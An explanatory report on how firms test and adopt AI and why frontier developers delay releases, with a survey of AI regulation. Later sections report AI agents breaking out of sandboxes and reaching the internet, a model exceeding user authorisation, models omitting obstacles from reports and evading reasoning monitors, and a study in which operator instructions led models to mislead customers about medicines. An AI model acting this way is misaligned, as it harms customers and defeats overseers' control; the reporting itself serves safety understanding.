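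A company's industry matters more than its size in whether it uses AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use in early May was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes publishing and software, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Companies copying one another within each industry could produce this pattern, since they watch their direct competitors most closely. A simpler possible explanation is that language models are more useful to people who write and analyse documents all day. To tell which is right, researchers would need to know not only adoption rates but also how many firms ran a pilot first, and whether those that did made different choices.

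Companies have at times planned to adopt AI faster than they actually did. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compares businesses' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their later forecasts were more accurate. In early 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Late that year, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did.

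If firms were rushing to adopt AI, many would have done so without planning to, and use would have far exceeded these forecasts. But a firm can plan its adoption months ahead and still never test the model. The same working paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Some adopters may have bought it before they knew what it was good for, although a new technology can also prove useful in ways no pilot would have predicted.

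## What has hasty adoption led to, and what does careful adoption require?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used a chatbot for much of its customer service and later partly reversed the decision. In December 2023 it stopped hiring except for engineers so that AI could take over some of the work. It was also cutting costs before a planned share sale. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that by May 2024 the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, helped with two-thirds of customer-service requests and did the work of 700 full-time agents.

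In February 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that humans do. In May the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to Fortune (2025).

The figures for the chatbot measured how much work it did, which is little evidence of whether customers got the right answer. The published accounts don't explain how Klarna tested the chatbot or how much the lower quality cost. Klarna also kept the chatbot, and a spokesperson said the company would still not replace most employees who left. The case is therefore a reason not to judge a chatbot mainly on cost, but it is only weak evidence against using one at all.

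Other purchases fail less visibly. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes a law firm that spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. One of its lawyers found the tool's summaries rigid and kept using ChatGPT for drafting. She did not trust ChatGPT with important contracts either, because it repeated the same mistakes. A week's trial with a few lawyers might have revealed their preference before the firm paid. But this is one anonymous lawyer's account, and her colleagues may have liked the tool.

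### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

*The GenAI Divide*, from MIT's NANDA project, is also the source of the best-known statistic about AI failure. In August 2025, Fortune reported that about 5% of pilots led to rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. Many outlets shortened this to "95% of pilots fail."

The report's own figures are shares of all the organisations studied:

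| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. The podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that if 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (Wiblin (2026)). The same calculation gives a success rate of 80% for general-purpose chatbots.

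The difference could change an adopter's decision. In the earlier example, adoption costs $1m, success returns $2.4m and a pilot costs $0.1m. If 5% of such projects work, even running a pilot first loses $0.03m on average, so the company is better off doing nothing. If 25% work, running a pilot first gains $0.25m on average, while adopting at once loses $0.4m.

A pilot that ends without adoption isn't necessarily a failure, since it may have spared the company a tool that doesn't work. If few pilots lead to full use, companies may be choosing bad projects, or they may be using pilots successfully to rule out bad tools.

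The 5% figure is unreliable. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. If the figure comes from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. With three successes out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 16%. Fortune reported a sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

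The definition of success also varies. In one place, a tool succeeds if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In another, it must get past the pilot phase and have measurable targets. According to the summary, 95% of organisations get "zero return", although the report describes savings of $2m to $10m a year at some companies and widespread use of chatbots.

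Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that their figures rest on individual interviews and that their sample may not be representative. They also recommend AI systems that learn from feedback, and name NANDA's technology as part of the solution. Wiblin says all four of them were developing or selling such technology. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the scholar Kevin Werbach calling on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

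Wiblin also overreaches when he says that a quarter of custom tools "rapidly turn a profit". Under the report's definition, an executive's remark about productivity was enough to count a tool. The report is too weak to support either pessimism or optimism. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, notes that two months later people were eagerly sharing a Wharton report in which 75% of companies already saw a positive return.

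### More adoption, with little change in reported profit

A larger survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), had less dramatic results. It covered 1,719 people and was carried out for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among those at organisations with more than $1bn in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

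Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the year before. Some of the others may not know AI's effect on earnings, and some may have adopted it too recently for it to show. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but an employee who saves an hour a day doesn't raise profit unless the company uses that hour for something.

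These are people's opinions about their own organisations, and about 44% of those who answered questions about their personal use of AI were top executives, who may be judging projects they approved. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, so it benefits if readers conclude they need help turning individual gains into profit.

The survey is more useful for comparing expectations with what happened later. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, 14% said it had. The pattern was the same among 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39%.

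Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and described its value as significant. Their organisations were twice as likely as others to have a defined way to measure AI's impact, and more often specified when a person had to check the output. This fits the case for careful adoption, but the selection criteria may explain part of the link. An organisation that doesn't measure AI's effects will struggle to say that AI produced 5% of its earnings.

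### A company that doubled its output

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the shared program.

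The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attributed only part of this increase to AI, a rise of about 46%, after comparing each programmer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

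The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that programmers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They produced more new features and bug fixes. Because He and colleagues had no records of the original faults, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new mistakes made with AI.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%.

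| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

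The company succeeded by its own measure, since it did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the automated reviewers may also have caught mistakes that a tired colleague would have missed. But the measure does not count security flaws nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain, so it could not show whether the loss of human review had done any harm.

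The company also didn't run a careful trial. It set the target for everyone, and programmers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. If it had first given the tools to randomly chosen teams, it could have measured their effect with much more confidence before extending them to the rest. He and colleagues also call the company an unusually favourable site, since it paid for AI tools without limits on use, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

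Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write, also let much AI-assisted work through unchecked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. Some of the AI-assisted changes may have been simple enough to need little checking.

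### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows programmers' output after adopting each of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

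| Measure of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted lines of code would report a much larger gain than the 30% found by counting releases. Neither count measures the software's quality. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

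Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted output and the human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. Suppose a stage depends equally on both and human effort stays the same. Its output is then

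Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code compared with before. Tripling the code raises output by 24%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the people are now the bottleneck.

An adopter can then either accept the smaller gain or spend more on the later stages. Dropping the checks instead only makes output look higher until the mistakes appear. The estimates come mostly from public projects and don't cover software that companies write for internal use. AI that can reliably review code would also ease the bottleneck, and agents have improved a great deal since 2022, when these data begin.

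### Instructions that the developer never tested

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities and general conduct, but each adopter uses a model with its own documents, customers and software, and the results can differ even within one company. In the study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022. In older collections, the estimated increase was 12% and could have been due to chance, so a pilot on new code would have been a poor guide to the effect on older code.

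An adopter also writes the model's standing instructions, and these can undermine protections that the developer built in. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested this on eight models, using 32 situations they wrote in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each situation, the products that earned the seller most could also do the customer most harm. Each had five versions of the instructions. The mildest asked for a neutral assistant, and the most extreme told the model that only revenue mattered and to leave out warnings that might put off a buyer.

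One AI model played the customer over several turns and pressed for harmful answers. Another scored the tested model's conduct from 1, when it protected the customer, to 10, when it fully complied with the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. These are the rates under the most extreme instructions:

| Model | Healthcare | All areas |
|---|---|---|
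| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

Six of the eight models failed in 17% to 41% of cases. Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. Gemini told someone with diabetes that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe. With neutral instructions, the average score across all models was 1.08, so tests under those conditions would have given little warning. The models did not become more careful as the possible harm grew, and five of them did worse in the more dangerous situations.

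Few respectable companies would write the most extreme instructions, so the rates don't apply to ordinary shopping assistants. But milder wording did not prevent every failure. Grok was told only to help customers and mention premium products where appropriate, and it helped an influencer promote a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin. Mistral helped a 19-year-old plan to deceive their parents about a trip to Syria, despite neutral instructions that put safety first.

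The experiment has other limits. Its customers were simulated and spoke only English, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Petrova and Burden don't state how many times they ran each situation, and they give inconsistent counts of catastrophic conversations, more than 350 in one place and 500 in another. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, which could suggest bias, but OpenAI and Google models used as judges favoured Claude models by a similar margin on related conversations. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's.

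Two of the models had almost no failures, so an adopter can avoid much of this danger by choosing well. To choose, the adopter has to test each model with the instructions it plans to use.

### Setting a limit and testing on real cases

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read 100,000 claim letters a year and extract the policy number, the date and the amount claimed. The insurer should first decide what counts as a mistake and how many it can accept. If the model saves $2 a letter and an average mistake costs $100 to fix, the saving disappears once the model makes two more mistakes per 100 letters than the insurer's clerks do. The insurer might therefore set a limit of 1%, which preserves half the saving if the clerks make almost no mistakes.

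It should also measure how often the clerks make mistakes, since a model that errs 1% of the time is an improvement on people who err 3% of the time. A low average error rate can still include rare, disastrous mistakes, so a mistake that might delay payment for urgent surgery needs a separate, stricter limit.

Next, the insurer should test the model on its own past letters, for which it knows the right answers. It should choose them at random, because a seller's examples will probably be easy. It should use one set of letters to improve the instructions and a fresh set for the test, because the instructions may work only on the letters used to improve them.

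Suppose the model makes no mistakes in 300 letters. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The insurer can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 letters.

Lower limits need much larger tests:

| Error rate to rule out | Mistakes in 100,000 uses | Cases needed with no mistakes | Cases needed with one mistake |
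|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible error rate, here 3/300, or 1%.

This arithmetic holds only if the test letters resemble future ones and someone notices every mistake. If only 15 of the 300 letters are handwritten, the error rate for handwritten letters could be up to 18% even if the model makes no mistakes on them in the test. The insurer should test more handwritten letters separately or keep giving them to clerks. For very rare and serious mistakes, no affordable test may be large enough, so a person has to check the decisions where such a mistake could happen.

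### A pilot that can end in "no"

Old letters can't show how staff will behave once they have the tool, so the insurer should then run a pilot on new letters. Clerks should check every answer before anyone acts on it. They may start approving answers without reading them, particularly after hundreds of correct ones. The insurer can measure this by planting known mistakes among the answers. If clerks catch 40 of 50, they are probably catching about 80% of the real ones, which would make the true error rate about a quarter higher than the one they report.

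The insurer should also record how long checking takes during the pilot. At three minutes a letter, checking all 100,000 would take 5,000 hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. If the business case assumes that those jobs will disappear, the system tested in the pilot is safer than the one the insurer will use. Checking a random one in 20 would take only 250 hours, but most mistakes would then reach customers unnoticed.

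Before the pilot, the insurer needs to write down what result would end it. With a limit of 1%, it could stop if clerks find a seventh mistake within 300 letters. A model that just meets the limit would reach seven mistakes only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 3% would do so about 80% of the time. One mistake of the most serious kind could also end the pilot immediately. If clerks find between one and six mistakes, the insurer needs more letters to decide.

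It should set a maximum for those as well. A team that badly wants the tool could repeat the trial until one run had no errors. If the true error rate is 1%, five runs of 300 letters each give a 22% chance of at least one with no errors, so the team must count all 1,500 letters together. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on adoption should make the final decision, since managers can have personal reasons to avoid a pilot that might count against the tool.

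A company must also be able to stop using the tool. An insurer that dismisses its clerks at the start of a pilot will find it hard to act on a bad result. Klarna had to start hiring again after pausing hiring for more than a year, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Keeping the old process running for a few months costs money, but it lets the company turn the tool off the same day it sees a bad result.

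### Testing again after a change

A pilot's result applies to one model with one set of instructions. When the developer updates the model, the insurer should run its 300 letters again before switching, if it can choose when to switch. It should also rerun them after changing its own instructions, because in Petrova and Burden's experiment new instructions alone made a model that had behaved well lie about medicines.

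Repeating the test takes less work than running it the first time because the insurer already has the letters and the correct answers. But a test of 300 letters will reveal only large declines. It has a 95% chance of producing at least one mistake if the new model's error rate is 1%, and only a 26% chance if the rate is 0.1%. The insurer therefore has to keep checking answers at random during ordinary use and record which model version produced each answer.

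Such a record may not be enough to show what a new model changed. At the software company that doubled its output, He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but could not separate them from the rapid growth in AI use across the company over the same months. The usage logs did not record which model each programmer was using. The researchers think that knowing this would probably not have solved the problem, because each programmer's own use was growing too. The insurer's task is easier because it can give the same letters to the old and new models.

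## What has made developers wait, and which rules could make waiting cheaper?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted these groups to repair their programs before attackers had anything similar. It kept selling its Opus models in the meantime. On 9 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters against hacking requests.

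Those nine weeks cost Anthropic sales of its best model, but the net cost is hard to estimate because the announcement also advertised the company's skill to the security departments of large firms. A limited release also needs fewer chips, and Anthropic was buying as many as it could get, so a chip shortage may have been part of the reason for waiting. But Anthropic doubled its staff working on hacking safeguards before it released Fable 5, which it probably wouldn't have done if chips had been the only problem.

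### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model didn't keep closely enough to what users had authorised or tell them clearly enough what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the underlying trade-off. OpenAI wants agents to keep going when they meet obstacles, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but a persistent agent may also be more likely to bypass restrictions.

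OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on which October date OpenAI had intended. If OpenAI earns about as much as Anthropic's $1.3bn a week, and lost 2% of sales because the model was missing, the delay cost it between $60m and $175m.

OpenAI unveiled the replacement days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing may have been a coincidence. The episode shows that a developer can scrap a release and still attract investors, who might have been more alarmed by another break-in than by a late model. Business customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial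 interests partly favoured waiting in this case.

It is less clear whether the extra weeks fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the version that OpenAI scrapped. OpenAI published these results and released the model anyway.

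### When training stopped

OpenAI also paused training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began.

The second pause started on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and its own use of its most capable models, then resumed both on 1 October. During the pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its isolated research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, which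 let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new "offline world" for training and testing.

The search also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on. Attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's machines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The eleven-day pause therefore produced results that outsiders could use.

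This pause probably cost OpenAI little in immediate sales, since customers could still use its released models. OpenAI may have left its chips idle or put them to other work. If the next model comes out 11 days late, OpenAI would lose about $40m, under the same assumption of 2% of sales.

Anthropic's pause, which followed Claude's own break-ins during testing, is less well documented. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause did not keep a new product off the market for long. It probably slowed work on later models.

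All three pauses followed incidents that the developers had to explain to outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that knows of such activity and changes nothing would have a weak defence if someone sued it over the next case, and it could lose customers who care about security. These legal and commercial motives don't make the pauses insincere, but they suggest that a developer waits more readily after a visible accident than after an evaluator's warning.

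### Slowing down alone or together

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination between developers, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, as Wang and Soni pointed out.

OpenAI had paused training two days before that release, but it disclosed the pause only some days later, so Anthropic presumably did not know about it. If a developer keeps a pause private, its rivals have no chance to join it.

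In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for restraint. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he doubted any developer understood its models well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

By November the argument had moved from when to release the next models to whether to release them at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be sold safely. Some wanted to keep them inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would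 put profit first. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. But two dozen is a large number for such a report, and neither company denied that the debates were taking place.

One compromise would let outsiders use the models only through particular products for business, science or mathematics. According to Business Today, researchers warn that internal testing and use would remain risky. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public would also know less about the models most likely to escape. If an unreleased model speeds up a developer's own research, the developer benefits from it without selling it, and so loses less money by delaying release.

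Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering another version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November, the day before Mills' article appeared. It also reports that Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

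The new requirements are easier to describe than to enforce. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and release. A safety case may do little to make waiting more likely if the same company writes it, judges it and loses money when it fails.

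Embedded evaluators could help with that, but it isn't clear whether any have started work. The closest public example is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An evaluator who worked permanently inside the company could check them.

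### A common limit and how to measure it

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. They would then agree on the next level.

His main measure is how well a model predicts text during pre-training. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in the test, the score is

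L = −(1/N)·Σ ln p

This is called log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's scores and the abilities that appeared with them. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability of the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

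| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 reasons usefully in steps |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further major abilities, of unknown kind |

A limit based on this score could stop a developer before anyone knew what the next model could do. That matters because Pachocki thinks AI-assisted research could bring a burst of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

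The score is easy to compare within one company but not between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its score is 0.70 per token. If the other splits it into 182, its score is 0.50, and only that company would have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. But developers also use different test texts, and a model that has already seen the test text will predict it too well.

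Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists further problems that Pachocki admits. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement may mean a large gain in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit or a date for agreeing on it, and that Microsoft's AI chief said developers' scores were not directly comparable.

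OpenAI made a real concession with the proposal by publishing figures that show its competitors how far it has got. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks the measure is much better than computing power for pacing development, because a large part of recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. But as in the theoretical races, such figures may also show a rival that it is behind and prompt it to hurry.

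No agreement followed in November. Without one, a developer that stops at the limit still loses customers to one that doesn't.

### What existing laws change

Laws can shift a developer's decision by changing any quantity in the release-date model. A law might reduce the cost of delay, make developers bear more of the harm they cause, speed up testing, or stop rivals from gaining by cutting their own testing. Most laws now in force or on the way do little to reduce the cost of delay.

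| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Makes short testing costlier for every developer that sells in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Lets rivals and buyers see more |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Brings faster reports of incidents |
| Illinois's audits | Begin in 2028 | Make published claims more reliable |
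| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Adds auditors without legal force |
| EU product liability directive | Covers products first sold after 9 December 2026 | Makes sellers bear more of the harm |

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This summer the EU postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not the duties of developers of general-purpose models.

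Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.1bn, and 3% of that is about $1bn. If each week of delay costs a developer $26m, skipping four weeks of outside tests saves it $104m. A $1bn fine would outweigh that saving if the chance of paying it were above roughly 10%. But the Act doesn't say how long tests must last. The 20 business days come from the code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply. A developer could run shorter tests and argue that they were good enough, and the Commission has not yet had time to build a record of decisions on this.

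California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It applies in full to developers that have more than $500m in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so they can no longer sell a model for weeks before reporting on it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

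The law's maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes, so the law depends more on embarrassment, employees and lawsuits than on fines. It lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. It also does not require developers to publish how long their tests lasted.

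New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Faster reports could help other developers avoid the same accident, but would not lengthen pre-release testing. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could reveal that a developer had ignored its own framework. Officials in California may have to wait for an employee or journalist to tell them.

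The federal government has acted without a general rule. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that President Trump had not yet issued an expected order that could require developers to share new models with the government before release. That same month, his administration used export controls against Fable 5, which was already on sale. A developer that cannot predict such action has some reason to give government testers early access, and Anthropic has since promised to do so. But a fixed procedure before release would burden everyone less than a sudden suspension afterwards.

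On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on superintelligence. Its main commitments are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could still help if they published how long each company tested its models, because a company considering a longer test would then know whether its rivals were doing the same. If the reports stay confidential, the accord will do very little to change the race to release models.

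### Permission before training or release

A stricter system would take the release decision away from the developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could build one in stages. Developers would first have to notify the government of a large training run, then submit a safety case for it, and eventually get approval before starting it. A regulator would also examine the results of independent tests before release. If the results were unsatisfactory, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger protections or further training.

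Such a release gate directly forces all rivals to wait. In the invented example of two developers, both would earn $30m more if a rule made them test for 5.5 weeks instead of 2.8. The rule would have to cover nearly everyone who could take their customers, and the developers would still lose whatever buyers would have paid for an earlier release.

Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year. American developers now release or update perhaps a dozen models in a busy month. If every one of them needed 20 business days of government testing, the regulator would need about a dozen teams at once. With too few testers, models would wait longer without being tested more thoroughly. The regulator could avoid this, and speed up testing as well as standardise it, by checking small updates quickly and starting on large ones during training.

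Approval also has to be hard to evade. Belfield describes a proposal for checking data centres in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A free chip can answer in time, so one that doesn't may be in use for undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy, but not what it is computing. Developers could use similar checks to confirm that their rivals were observing a shared pause, although each developer would need to trust the auditor and account for all its chips.

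Governments could also make access to advanced chips conditional on following the rules, so that a developer that refused would struggle to train its next model. This would give regulators much more leverage than a $1m fine. It would work less well if developers learned to do more with fewer chips, and Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling then. The METR employee's point about efficiency suggests this is already a problem. Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of computing may not cover capable models trained with less.

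When Belfield wrote, an executive order required American developers to report their large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies that had prepared to comply gained no lasting advantage, so they have a reason to wait for legislation before investing in the next scheme.

### Making failure costlier and waiting cheaper

Liability addresses the other half of the problem, the harm that developers don't pay for. In the invented example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would test for 14.8 weeks instead of 5.5, even without a rule on testing times. Courts would only have to deal with developers whose models had hurt someone.

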